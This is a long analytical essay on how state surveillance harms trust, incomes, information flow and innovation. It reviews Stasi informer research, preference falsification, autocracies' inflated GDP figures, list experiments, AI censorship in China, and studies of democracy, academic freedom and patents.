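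Informers who actively spied made up 0.38% of the population in the average county, but the share ranged from 0.12% to 1.03%. One reason is that the Stasi let its district offices decide how to secure their own territory, although the East German state was otherwise highly centralised. Differences between districts explain just over a quarter of the variation between counties. Counties with fewer people also had more informers per head. The strength of local opposition in 1953, the type of industry and pre-war politics explain little of the remaining variation.

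Some of the variation may have been due to how zealous local officers were. Historians have suggested this for Cottbus, a district on the Polish border with an unusually high density of informers. Frankfurt an der Oder and Dresden also bordered Poland, so the border alone can't explain Cottbus's high density.

Districts also differed in their methods. Magdeburg had fewer informers per head than Cottbus, but it accounted for 17% of the telephone conversations the Stasi bugged, though it had only 8% of the population. A county with few informers could therefore still be under heavy surveillance. If phone tapping did similar harm, comparing counties only by their informers would understate the total effect of surveillance.

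### From informers to income

Two mechanics might think about opening a garage together, with one putting in savings and the other keeping the accounts. If years of living among informers have taught them to confide in nobody, they may both stay in their old jobs. Employers who distrust their staff also spend more time checking on them. People may even study less, because training helps them only if employers later hire and promote them fairly.

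East Germany allowed little private business, so most of this could happen only after 1990. The study therefore measures the lasting damage from surveillance in a market economy, not the harm it did to East Germany while the Stasi was operating.

Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, because comparing all counties with many and few informers would mix the effect of the Stasi with the effect of whatever had attracted it. The neighbouring counties had much in common but came under different Stasi offices. Districts had no power to make laws, so few other policies should have differed across the border. The government had drawn these borders only in 1952, and the districts disappeared after reunification.

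The data on individuals come from a household survey that reached East Germany in June 1990. The researchers gave each person the informer density of the county where they had lived in 1989, and followed them until 2010 even if they moved. Their equation was:

Yᵢ = α + βS꜀ + δXᵢ + φH꜀ + ν_b + μ_p + εᵢ

Yᵢ is an outcome for person i, such as income, S꜀ is the informer density in the county where they lived in 1989, and β is the effect of informer density on that outcome. Xᵢ covers the person's age and sex, and H꜀ covers the county's size, industries and pre-war history. ν_b removes everything that the two counties in a pair have in common, and μ_p removes lasting differences between Germany's pre-war provinces.

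A county's informer density might still reflect something local, such as a troublesome factory. The researchers therefore used the average density in the other counties of the same district as an instrumental variable. If this average is 0.5% on one side of a border and 0.3% on the other, the method predicts more informers on the first side, regardless of conditions in the two border counties. It then uses only that predicted difference to estimate the effect of surveillance.

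The table shows the estimated effect of raising informer density by one standard deviation, which is a little over a third of the average density. The trust figures are converted from standard deviations.

| Outcome | Average | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts strangers | 12% | −3 points | −5 to −1 |
| Intends to vote | 79% | −4.5 points | −8.7 to −0.3 |
| Monthly income, if working | About €1,500 | −5% (€84) | −9% to −2% |
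| Share of time unemployed | 10% | +1.4 points | +0.4 to +2.4 |
| Self-employed, if working | 5% | −1.6 points | −3.0 to −0.2 |

People from more heavily watched counties were also less interested in politics and less inclined to return favours. The effect on self-employment is large relative to the average rate of 5%, but it is the least certain of the findings. The comparison involves only 14 districts, which makes ordinary margins of error unreliable. The other results held up under two stricter tests, but the self-employment result narrowly missed even the loose 10% threshold for statistical significance.

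### Whether distrust explains the lower income

The timing partly supports the idea that distrust led to lower income. Political interest and engagement were already lower in heavily watched counties just after reunification, while the effects on income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s. But the survey didn't ask about trust in strangers until 2003. By then, people could have become less trusting because they had spent years out of work.

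Lichter and colleagues also checked whether the economic effects shrank once they controlled for trust, willingness to return favours, and political involvement. The effect on years of education almost disappeared, and the effect on unemployment fell by more than half. The effect on income fell only from 5.7% to 4.2%, so these measures explain about a quarter of it. The researchers could not test whether the measures explain the effect on self-employment, because that effect had already disappeared in the smaller group who answered all the questions.

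Education seems to matter more. A one-standard-deviation increase in informers was associated with 0.28 fewer years of education, which would account for about half of the lost income. Some of this lost education could be due to the Stasi keeping people out of universities. Lichter and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because the effect was at least as strong for people aged 16 to 29 in 1989, who had the best chance to catch up afterwards. However, the Stasi could also have blocked this group's studies during the 1980s, so the comparison can't rule out that explanation.

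The study therefore can't fully separate the effects of being watched from those of being punished. Controlling for political arrests hardly changed the results, but arrest records don't include other punishments, such as losing a university place.

### Were the watched counties already different?

Across East Germany, people from counties with more informers were slightly more trusting. The relationship turned negative only when the researchers compared neighbouring counties across a border. They suggest that the Stasi may have sent more informers to places with stronger communities and better economic prospects. That is plausible, but it means the negative result depends heavily on the border comparison.

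Several checks support the comparison. Informer density in the 1980s did not predict pre-war differences between paired counties in unemployment, self-employment, voting or religion. The estimates were also more precise where a district border divided an old province, so that the counties on both sides shared a longer history. Neither differences in Communist Party membership among local elites nor distance from West Germany explained the results.

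The pre-war check offers limited reassurance because it uses only 102 observations and its margins of error are too wide to rule out sizeable differences. The controls also changed the results more than they should have if the paired counties were nearly identical. Without the controls or the instrument, the estimated effect on trust was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

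The education results for people born before 1945 raise another doubt. In counties with more informers, these people were less likely to have vocational training, yet most would have finished training by the mid-1960s, long before the informer network reached its full size in the late 1970s. Perhaps those counties were already under heavier surveillance or already different in other ways. The study makes a good case that informers did lasting harm, but the size of that harm is uncertain.

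Lichter and colleagues calculate that without the Stasi, the income gap between East and West Germany could have been smaller by up to about half. This estimate needs particular caution because it assumes that going from the average density of informers to none would raise income at the same rate as the smaller differences they observed. Every county in their data had some informers, so nobody can check that assumption. The damage may also be fading, since the effects were smaller for people born after 1973.

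### Migration and the missing patents

Millions of East Germans could move west once the Berlin Wall fell. If the most capable people left heavily watched counties first, those counties would have become poorer even if surveillance had not affected the people who stayed.

The 2015 draft found signs of such an exodus, estimating that spying could explain about 40% of the fall in East Germany's county populations by 2009. But this result appeared only after Lichter and colleagues allowed trends to differ between districts. Without that adjustment, the estimates for most years had the opposite sign.

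The 2019 version deals with migration better because it follows people who moved. Informer density had no significant effect on whether people left their home county, and the economic results were similar for movers and stayers. The survey missed anyone who went west before June 1990, but those early migrants were generally less educated, so their departure is unlikely to explain why the people who stayed earned less.

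Migration is a much bigger problem for the draft's finding on innovation. The draft compared patents per head in the late 1920s with those from 1993 to 2005, and found that heavily watched counties fell behind. With one standard deviation fewer informers, a county would have had 2.4 more patents per 100,000 people by 2005, an increase of about 20%.

The yearly estimates are shaky, though. There was no clear effect until 1998, and in the researchers' preferred version only the 2005 estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. The decline also began just as a second wave of migrants, younger and better educated than the first, started to leave. The researchers say their departure may have caused it. Inventors who moved to Munich would still invent, but their patents would no longer count for the county they had left.

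The patent finding does not appear in the later versions. The abstract of the August 2016 version (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2016) does not mention it, and the 2019 version contains no patent results. The abstract of the journal article, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021), reports lower trust, income and self-employment and higher unemployment, but does not mention patents. The switch from county to individual data may be the reason, since a household survey doesn't record patents. Still, a result that appears only in an early draft is poor evidence that informers reduced innovation.

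The researchers deposited replication files (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2020), but no one else seems to have published a re-analysis. The closest substitute is a comparison of their own versions. In 2015 they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in informers reduced income by 12%, more than twice the later figure.

### What East Germany gained from spying abroad

The Stasi also stole technology from the West. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) tests whether the flow of information from East German informants in West Germany between 1970 and 1989 narrowed the total factor productivity gap between the same industries in the two countries.

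Espionage substantially raised East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's. Without it, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. West Germany was then about 3.6 times as productive, according to ITIF (2020), which summarises an earlier draft of the study. On those figures, East Germany reached about 28% of the West German level and would have reached only 24% without espionage.

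The same draft put the loss without espionage at 10.3%, so the estimate changed between versions. It also found a much larger gain in electronics, where espionage raised productivity by 41%. ITIF reports that the programme cost €11 million and created €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to one. But the €11 million can hardly include what factories spent turning stolen documents into working products, so the true return was probably much lower.

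Stolen designs might have freed East German engineers to work on new problems, or kept them busy copying Western machines. Total factor productivity can rise in both cases, so the measured gains don't show what happened to the country's own research. The gains were largest in industries already close to the West German level, which suggests that firms needed skilled engineers of their own to use what the spies sent.

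Espionage also helped East Germany catch up without extending what the world could do.

These gains don't count in favour of mass surveillance, because spying on a West German electronics firm is targeted monitoring, which East Germany could have done without recruiting informers in every town at home. Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* explains that most of the improvement came from a few high-quality pieces of information, not from collecting as much as possible.

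One can't subtract the losses in one study from the gains in the other, because Glitz and Meyersson measured the productivity of industries before 1990, while Lichter and colleagues measured what happened to individuals afterwards.

### Informers and machines

Cameras and algorithms may not damage trust between people the way informers did. Someone who suspects that a colleague is an informer has a reason to stop confiding in colleagues. A street camera may make people distrust the government, but it gives them no reason to suspect each other. Lichter and colleagues also expect their findings on trust between people to matter less as surveillance becomes electronic, though they think trust in institutions could still suffer.

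The fall in political interest and voting is therefore more likely to carry over to AI surveillance than the fall in trust between people. The harm to education and careers could also carry over wherever governments use the information they collect to decide who may study or get a job. AI could make this harm worse by searching millions of files for signs of disloyalty. People can also become careful about what they read and search for without suspecting anyone they know.

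If East German surveillance lowered self-employment by making potential business partners distrust each other, AI surveillance is less likely to have the same effect. The evidence for this effect on self-employment was also weaker.

The effects of software that reads private messages are harder to judge. Two friends might trust each other completely and still avoid discussing a risky plan by phone. They could meet in a park instead, which would not have helped if one of them had been an informer. But they might not bother, and this would most harm plans that depend on a quick exchange of ideas.

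Governments can also combine informers with AI surveillance. Lichter and colleagues cite reports that China still relies on a large network of informers, including a 2010 account of a police chief who boasted of recruiting one in 33 residents. That is more than three times the share in East Germany as a whole. In such places, AI surveillance would add to the damage informers have already done to trust. If a government replaced its informers with AI, people might trust their friends more even as the state learned more about them.

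## How fear hides opinions and knowledge from society and its rulers

A state can collect a great deal of information about its citizens and still misjudge them, because people who expect to be monitored change what they say. The loss from skipping a risky search falls mostly on the person who skips it, but keeping quiet about a mistake also harms everyone who might have acted on the warning.

The best-known theory of this silence is preference falsification, from Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). A private preference is what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*), and a public preference is what they tell others.

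People who say what they think risk punishment, such as losing a promotion or getting a visit from the police. But most people dislike pretending, and they speak up when the satisfaction of being honest outweighs the risk. The hope of changing the outcome hardly matters, because one voice among thousands rarely decides anything. The risk usually falls as more people speak up, since an employer can sack one critic more easily than fifty.

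Pressure to hide opinions can also come from outside government. Kuran applies the theory to India's caste system and to a time when few people in the United States openly opposed affirmative action. Surveillance can add to the pressure by making people face consequences for conversations that used to be private.

### Ten engineers and one threshold

The penalty for speaking out depends on how many others speak, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak first. Suppose ten engineers all privately expect a rail tunnel to fail. The first has a threshold of 0 and will object whatever the others do. The second will object once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first engineer's objection leads the second to object, those two objections lead the third to object, and so on until all ten have spoken.

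If the second engineer's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first still objects but nobody follows, because the other nine are all waiting for at least two people to object. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the manager hears one objection instead of ten and may decide that the critic is a crank. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point in 1978 about a crowd of potential rioters.

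Surveillance can therefore silence a group by deterring whoever would have spoken second, even if most members are no more afraid than before. Censors can get the same result by deleting the first objection before anyone else reads it. But a small change can also break the silence. If one outspoken visitor joined the first critic, there would be two critics, and all the other engineers would follow.

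The ten could also be scientists who doubt an accepted theory. A new idea usually needs a second person to back it, with a laboratory, a loan or a kind word, before cautious people will risk supporting it. If everyone waits for someone else to go first, an unorthodox idea may find no allies even though most of the group privately likes it.

### When people no longer have doubts to hide

In Kuran's theory, people who hide an opinion must also hide the facts and arguments behind it, or others will guess what they think. An older engineer may know why a tunnel design leads to collapses, but trainees who never hear the argument will sincerely support the design. Kuran argues that acceptance of a system can become increasingly genuine in this way, even if people were only pretending at first.

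This loss could outlast the fear that caused it. People who kept quiet out of fear can say what they know once the danger passes, but people who never learned it have to rediscover it. It is also hard to measure, because even a perfectly anonymous survey would find no gap between what the trainees say and what they think.

China's online encyclopedias show how knowledge can disappear from public view. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, report that Baidu Baike, the main Chinese one, had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 killing of protesters in Beijing, and that the site returned an error when they tried to create one. Chinese-language Wikipedia covers the event, but China blocks it and few people there make the effort to bypass the block.

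### False reports to the top

Officials also have reasons to falsify what they report. Suppose harvest figures pass through five levels of government and each official adds 5% to please a superior. The total reaches the top about 28% too high, though each official told only a small lie. Planners may then export grain that the country needs. The error tends to last, because whoever corrects it has to admit to the earlier lie.

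In 1937 the Soviet census counted millions fewer people than Stalin had led the country to expect, partly because of famine. The state executed the civil servants in charge, an extreme case that the Becker Friedman Institute mentions in its summary of economist Luis Martinez's work. The officials who ran the next census therefore had a strong reason to report a larger population.

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) used satellite images of the earth at night to look for exaggerated growth figures. Growing economies give off more light, which governments can't easily fake. Martinez compared changes in light with reported GDP growth in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than other countries, which suggests that they exaggerated more.

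Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so they would report true growth of 2% as 2.7%. After twenty years at those rates, reported GDP would be about 15% too high.

The gap remained after controlling for development and economic structure, such as the mix of industries, which might make light relate differently to output in autocracies even without lying. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, in an early version (Martinez, 2017), found more exaggeration when lying would help most: in years of low growth, before elections and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. Martinez told the University of Chicago's Harris School that autocracies inflate public investment and government spending but avoid inflating trade, which other countries can check (*Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*).

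These patterns make deliberate exaggeration the most likely explanation. The 35% figure is less certain, because estimates of exaggeration shrink considerably when economists allow the link between light and output to vary by country.

The satellite evidence also can't show whether officials are deceiving the ruler or the ruler is ordering false figures for the public and keeping the true ones. Some officials look for their own ways to check the figures. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007, Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, treated GDP figures as "for reference only" and relied on measures such as electricity use. Martinez also compared political systems, not levels of surveillance, so the exaggeration might be just as large in an autocracy with few cameras.

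### Measuring hidden opinions

Researchers can estimate how many people hide a view without learning who they are. In a list experiment, they randomly split respondents into two groups. Each person in the first group sees the names of three politicians and says how many they support, but not which ones. The second group does the same with a fourth, sensitive name added to the list.

In January 2015, Russians who were shown a list of three names supported 1.11 of them on average, while those whose list also included Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81% supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they supported him, and chance could explain the difference between 81% and 86%.

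Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* that the gap had grown to between 9 and 23 percentage points by 2020 and 2021. Greater fear among Russians could explain the growth, but the researchers also ran the experiment with figures whom Russians had little reason to fear discussing, such as the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro. The table shows the support they measured in 2021.

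| Figure | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin (March) | 63% | 40% or 44%, depending on the list |
| Fidel Castro (March) | 56% | 34% |
| Leonid Brezhnev, Soviet leader (June) | 61% | 39% |
| Pavel Grudinin, Communist Party candidate (June) | 30% | 18% |
| Alexei Navalny, jailed opposition leader (March) | 22% | 23% |

Support for Castro and Brezhnev fell about as much as support for Putin, although people had no obvious reason to lie about them. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer, an error called artificial deflation. Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification. Deflation should have lowered Navalny's support too, so his result suggests that a few Russians concealed their support for him when asked directly.

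*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) surveyed 1,602 internet users in China in 2018. When asked directly, 90.4% said they trusted the central government, but the share fell to 76.7% in a list experiment, a method that conceals each person's answer. For local government, the figures were 72.3% and 67%. The largest gap concerned the removal of the presidential term limit that March. Among people who took a side, 59.6% openly supported the change, but the list experiment put support at about 37%.

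Earlier list experiments on trust in China's central government or national leaders produced widely different results. Nicholson and Huang cite a 4-point gap in a face-to-face national survey and gaps of 25 and 28 points in two online ones. Artificial deflation could explain some or all of these gaps, since it apparently produced a 22-point gap for Castro.

Comparing the central and local governments partly avoids this problem. Both questions used the same list, so deflation should have lowered the two figures by similar amounts, yet the gap was 8.4 points larger for the central government. People may therefore have been hiding more distrust of Beijing than of their local officials. But the local figure is so imprecise that true trust in local government could be below 50%, and the difference between the two gaps might be due to chance.

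People also hide distrust for reasons other than fear. Nicholson and Huang found that people who generally adapt their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did.

*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) measures self-censorship another way, by comparing how often people decline to answer questions about their rulers with how often they decline to answer less sensitive political questions. It also cites experiments in which Chinese respondents were no more likely to give politically correct answers when told that the Communist Party was behind the survey. They may not have been afraid, or they may have assumed that the party would see their answers anyway.

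Some Chinese citizens almost certainly hide their political opinions, but the share could be a few per cent or more than a quarter. Someone who won't criticise the president in a survey may still tell a colleague that a turbine is badly designed. How often people who hide political opinions also hide technical knowledge probably depends on how closely leaders tie themselves to particular projects and theories.

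### Why rulers can survive without knowing

In December 1989, Romania's communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, gave a speech in Bucharest to a crowd that party officials had assembled. He was visibly shocked when the crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the scene to introduce a problem that the economist Ronald Wintrobe described. The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler knows about what they think, and the more reason the ruler has to feel insecure.

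Their model shows how fear makes applause uninformative. Let p be the chance that a ruler is popular before anyone has cheered, and q the chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler out of fear. A popular ruler always gets cheers. After the cheering, the chance that the ruler is popular is:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose the initial chance that a ruler is popular, p, is 40%, and people always cheer a ruler they like. If the chance that they cheer a ruler they dislike, q, is 10%, cheering raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 87%. If fear pushes q up to 90%, cheering raises that chance only to 43%, so the ruler learns almost nothing from it.

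Rulers who don't know what people think won't necessarily fall, however. In the model, a very repressive state can send out its security forces so cheaply that it does so whether or not it faces a threat. Rulers of moderately repressive states are more vulnerable, because they sometimes hold back their forces and gamble that public support is sincere.

Security forces can stop a hidden opposition, but they can't fix economic mistakes such as a badly designed dam. A repressive government may last for decades while its errors accumulate, so its survival is poor evidence that it is well informed.

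### Whether AI can infer what people hide

If people's words mislead, a government might learn more from what they do. A manager who praises the economy at work may be moving savings abroad, and software that searches bank records could detect the transfers. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI might turn autocracies' concentration of information from a handicap into an advantage. Farrell (2023) disputes this in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*.

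AI could also reduce a ruler's dependence on officials. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* counts help with disloyal subordinates among AI's main advantages for autocrats. The political scientist Margaret Roberts similarly told Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that a machine does not have the private incentives of a human informant.

The argument is strongest for physical facts. Fear doesn't change the reading on an electricity meter, and satellite images can show that a reported harvest doesn't exist. But checking meters and fields doesn't require mass surveillance. Officials whose careers depend on the total can also tamper with the meters or with the software that adds up the readings.

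Opinions are harder to infer. To learn which behaviour goes with hidden discontent, an algorithm needs records of people's real views, and frightened people rarely reveal them. They can also hide the behaviour itself. Once managers learn that moving money abroad counts as a sign of disloyalty, some will move it less visibly.

The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem and has tested a version of it on censorship. According to Farrell, Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a real political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises. Adding more of the same censored data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

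Fear probably damages the data more than deletion does, because a platform can keep the posts it deletes and train software on them, but it has no record of what people were too afraid to write.

Foreign data only partly fill the gap. Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist, notes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that people on Chinese platforms use puns and coded slang that seldom appear on Western ones, and that human censors still make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

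The problem may have shrunk since Yang's experiment, which Farrell described in 2023. Newer language models have learned from much uncensored text, and Yang's Twitter result suggests that this should help censors. Chinese censors can act fast when they know what to look for. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Putin discussing how long people might live. Law reports that censors suppressed talk of "150 years old" on Chinese platforms, and that one user's joke about immortality never reached the intended colleague.

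But recognising a forbidden phrase is easier than understanding what a silent population thinks. *How Automated Censorship Works in China* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) found that an automated system's decisions differed notably from those of human censors, and concluded that the system's main strength was profiling users on a large scale. Such profiles could help police decide whom to visit, but the visits would give everyone else another reason to keep quiet.

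Even an accurate system produces many false alarms when real opponents are rare. In an invented example, 1,000 people in a city of a million are planning to protest. A system that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 990 protesters and 9,990 other people. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging anyone might cut the false alarms to about 1,000 but catch only 600 protesters. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this choice an unavoidable "calibration dilemma" and argues that it has caused China to swing between tightening and sudden loosening.

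Rulers can also know that people are unhappy and still not act. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that the Chinese protests against Covid lockdowns in 2022 grew over months despite heavy censorship and surveillance. Perhaps officials didn't realise how angry people were, or perhaps they knew and kept the policy anyway. Better surveillance could have helped only in the first case.

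### What censored data do to AI models

Censorship affects AI unrelated to policing, because companies train models on public text. Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings built from Baidu Baike and from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, which are closer together for words that people use in similar contexts. Compared with the Wikipedia embeddings, the Baidu Baike embeddings had words for democracy and freedom closer to words for chaos and decline, relative to words for stability and prosperity.

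The researchers then trained pairs of programs, identical except for their embeddings, to sort news headlines into positive and negative. In the best pair, the program that used Baidu Baike was right 82.8% of the time and the one that used Wikipedia 81.6%, so the censored source did not reduce overall accuracy. But the programs made different mistakes. One that used Baidu Baike gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy.

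Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't separate censorship from other differences between the two encyclopedias. Later work on language models comes closer to isolating the effect of state propaganda. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an open model extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media, and its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive.

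Text from state-coordinated media is already common in AI training data. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that researchers matched more than 3.1 million documents in a large public dataset to such media, or about 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language text. Among documents that mentioned Chinese political leaders or institutions, the share reached 23%. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. An official who used a model trained on that data to find out what Uyghurs think would partly be reading the words of state journalists.

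The damage to ordinary products seems small so far. Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, told Truex that Chinese models perform very well on most tasks, which have nothing to do with politics. She also described asking DeepSeek's chatbot about visiting the Great Wall. When the conversation reached Mao Zedong, the whole chat vanished, including the ticket information she wanted. Roberts said the chatbot had refused to answer or made mistakes when she used it to analyse Chinese legal documents.

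A firm may lose little if its chatbot avoids discussing Mao. Avoiding sensitive subjects would do more harm in work that depends on frank accounts of what went wrong, such as studying a failed economic policy or an epidemic that officials tried to hide.

### The criticism that rulers allow

Autocrats know that silence is dangerous, and many allow some criticism. Farrell notes that they run opinion polls that only officials can see and set up petition systems. In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, partly competitive elections reveal some discontent under controlled conditions. *The Digital Dilemma* (Stockmann and Luo, 2025) describes China as trying to keep its internet open enough to support the digital economy while tightening political control.

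Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors often let people criticise the government but suppress posts that could bring people together to act. Under such a rule, a resident could complain about a polluted river or a corrupt mayor, and Beijing could use the complaint to check what the mayor had reported. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) draws on their research, among other work.

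This reply weakens the claim that surveillance leaves rulers uninformed. It applies best to local, practical problems that leaders want to solve, which probably include many engineering failures. It applies less well when a complaint reflects badly on the leaders themselves. The survey evidence from China tentatively suggests that people conceal more about the central government than about local officials.

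The exemption may also do less for new ideas than for complaints. A complaint about a leaking dam is useful even if only one person makes it, because an inspector can go and look. Someone with an unorthodox theory needs other people to take it up, argue for it and work on it. If a censor tolerates lone critics but breaks up groups, an engineer can still object alone, but it becomes riskier for colleagues to join in.

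## What innovation under autocracy shows about surveillance

Autocracies usually punish dissent more harshly than democracies and give people less protection from surveillance, so if fear and silence seriously damage new ideas, autocracies should invent less. But the two also differ in many other ways, so we need other evidence to work out how much of any gap comes from surveillance.

### Why autocracy could slow invention or speed it up

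Inventors under an autocrat may lose what they build. Suppose a firm could spend $10 million on a new engine that would earn it $15 million. If there is a 40% chance that a minister's relative will seize the firm before the engine earns anything, expected earnings fall to $9 million. That is less than the engine costs, so the firm is better off not building it.

Rulers may also fear what inventions do to society. A new industry enriches people who owe the ruler nothing and brings workers together in cities. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the emperors of Russia and Austria held back railways in the early nineteenth century for such reasons.

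An autocrat can send money and talent towards a goal without first winning over voters or a parliament. Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, describe the argument that this helped China and Vietnam catch up quickly, because researchers there followed national priorities. This approach should work best when leaders know what they want, such as a chip that a foreign firm already makes, because they cannot order a discovery that nobody has thought of.

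Most of these arguments would hold in an autocracy with no cameras or informers, because officials' relatives can seize firms wherever courts are weak, and a ruler needs only a budget to fund a laboratory. Surveillance matters more to an argument that Yoon and colleagues take from the philosopher Karl Popper, that progress depends on people openly criticising each other's ideas.

### Democracy and income

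*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. It estimates that 25 years after a country becomes a democracy, its GDP per person is about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been, equivalent to about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

Countries tend to become democratic just after a slump, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of democracy with those of the slump and recovery. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore controlled for each country's GDP in the preceding years. They also used waves of democratisation in the surrounding region as an instrumental variable, since a country may follow its neighbours for reasons unrelated to its own economy. With this method, they estimated a gain of about 25%.

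The true gain could be larger still. If autocracies exaggerate their growth, as Martinez's satellite evidence suggests, a country that becomes democratic and starts reporting honestly will seem to have grown less than it did.

However, the researchers found no evidence that democracy raised total factor productivity, where the benefits of innovation should appear. Their three methods estimated changes of about −3%, −12% and +7% after 25 years, and chance could explain any of them. The gains seem to have come from more investment, schooling and health care, and from economic reforms. The margins of error on productivity are wide, so democracy may still have affected innovation, but the 20% figure is poor evidence that it did.

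### Why studies of patents disagree

Democracies produce more innovation than autocracies on average, but becoming a democracy may not make a country more innovative. In *Does democracy cause innovation?*, Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017) used difference-in-differences on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010 and found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, their originality or how often later patents cited them.

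*The impacts of democracy on innovation*, by Wang, Feng and colleagues, covers 132 countries from 1980 to 2017. Yoon and colleagues cite it as evidence that democracy promotes innovation, but it counts trademark applications as well as patents. Trademarks protect brand names, so an increase may reflect more new businesses without any new technology.

Yoon and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by looking for indirect effects in 121 countries from 2000 to 2010. They estimate that a move from clear autocracy to clear democracy, 12 points on a 21-point scale, raises a country's American patents by 5.9% through freer information, though the evidence for this effect is borderline. In one of their checks, democracy also had a negative direct effect, and the estimated overall effect was about 29% fewer patents, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

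Their measure of free information was a press freedom index that covers censorship and attacks on journalists. It isn't a measure of surveillance.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. A new democracy can free its newspapers in a month but may need decades to build good universities and train a generation of researchers. Yoon and colleagues looked for an effect on patents only two years after a change in democracy, so they could have missed most of the benefit.

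Statistical controls can also hide democracy's benefits. Yoon and colleagues held income and years of schooling constant, but Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy raises both income and school enrolment. If better-educated people invent more, Yoon and colleagues' comparison leaves out this part of democracy's effect.

The type of industry also seems to matter. *Authoritarian Surveillance, Innovation and Growth* (Klarl, Karpa and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which political freedom helped innovation in high-tech industries but had an unclear or negative effect in low-tech ones. The average effect across all industries and countries could therefore be close to zero even if freedom matters a great deal in high-tech industries.

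### Academic freedom and patents

Research on universities is more directly about the people who produce new ideas. *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) compared patents with experts' ratings of academic freedom in 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. When a country's academic freedom rose by one standard deviation, its patent applications were 41% higher two years later. Citations to its patents were 29% higher after five years, with the number of patents held constant.

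One of the five ratings behind the index measures how free campuses are from politically motivated surveillance and security intrusions. A one-standard-deviation improvement in this rating was associated with about 44% more patent applications. This is the most direct cross-country evidence on surveillance and invention, but it can't isolate the effect of surveillance. The five ratings rise and fall together, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.95, because a government that sends informers into lecture halls usually also controls what lecturers teach. The rating for freedom to research and teach gave almost the same result.

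The 41% may also reflect other changes. Patents were already 40% higher in the same year as the academic freedom rating, although research usually takes years to produce a patent. Academic freedom changes slowly, so a given year's rating partly reflects freedom in earlier years, which could explain this. But the same pattern would appear if something else, such as a general opening of the economy, raised both freedom and patents.

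Audretsch and colleagues tried to address this by using past democracy as an instrumental variable, which gave increases of 56% to 61%. This method works only if democracy affects patents through academic freedom alone. They acknowledge that this may not be true, and democracy could easily affect patents through investment or property rights.

The link was much stronger among the 25 countries with the most patents, where a one-standard-deviation increase in freedom was associated with more than twice as many applications. Among countries outside the top 75, the same increase was associated with about 6% fewer. This fits the idea that freedom matters most at the frontier. But the top group is defined by total patents, so it includes countries whose patents had risen sharply for any reason, which could inflate the result.

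### The Spanish Inquisition

The Spanish Inquisition prosecuted people for religious offences from 1478 to 1834. Cases began with secret denunciations, often from relatives or acquaintances, and more than a quarter of trials concerned things people had said or written. *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution* (Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth, 2021) used records of 67,521 trials to test whether the places the Inquisition persecuted most are poorer today.

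For each municipality, they took the years with surviving records and calculated the share in which the Inquisition tried at least one local person. They estimated current income from satellite images of night-time lights, because official local figures are incomplete and distorted by tax evasion. They controlled for population, geography, region and social class.

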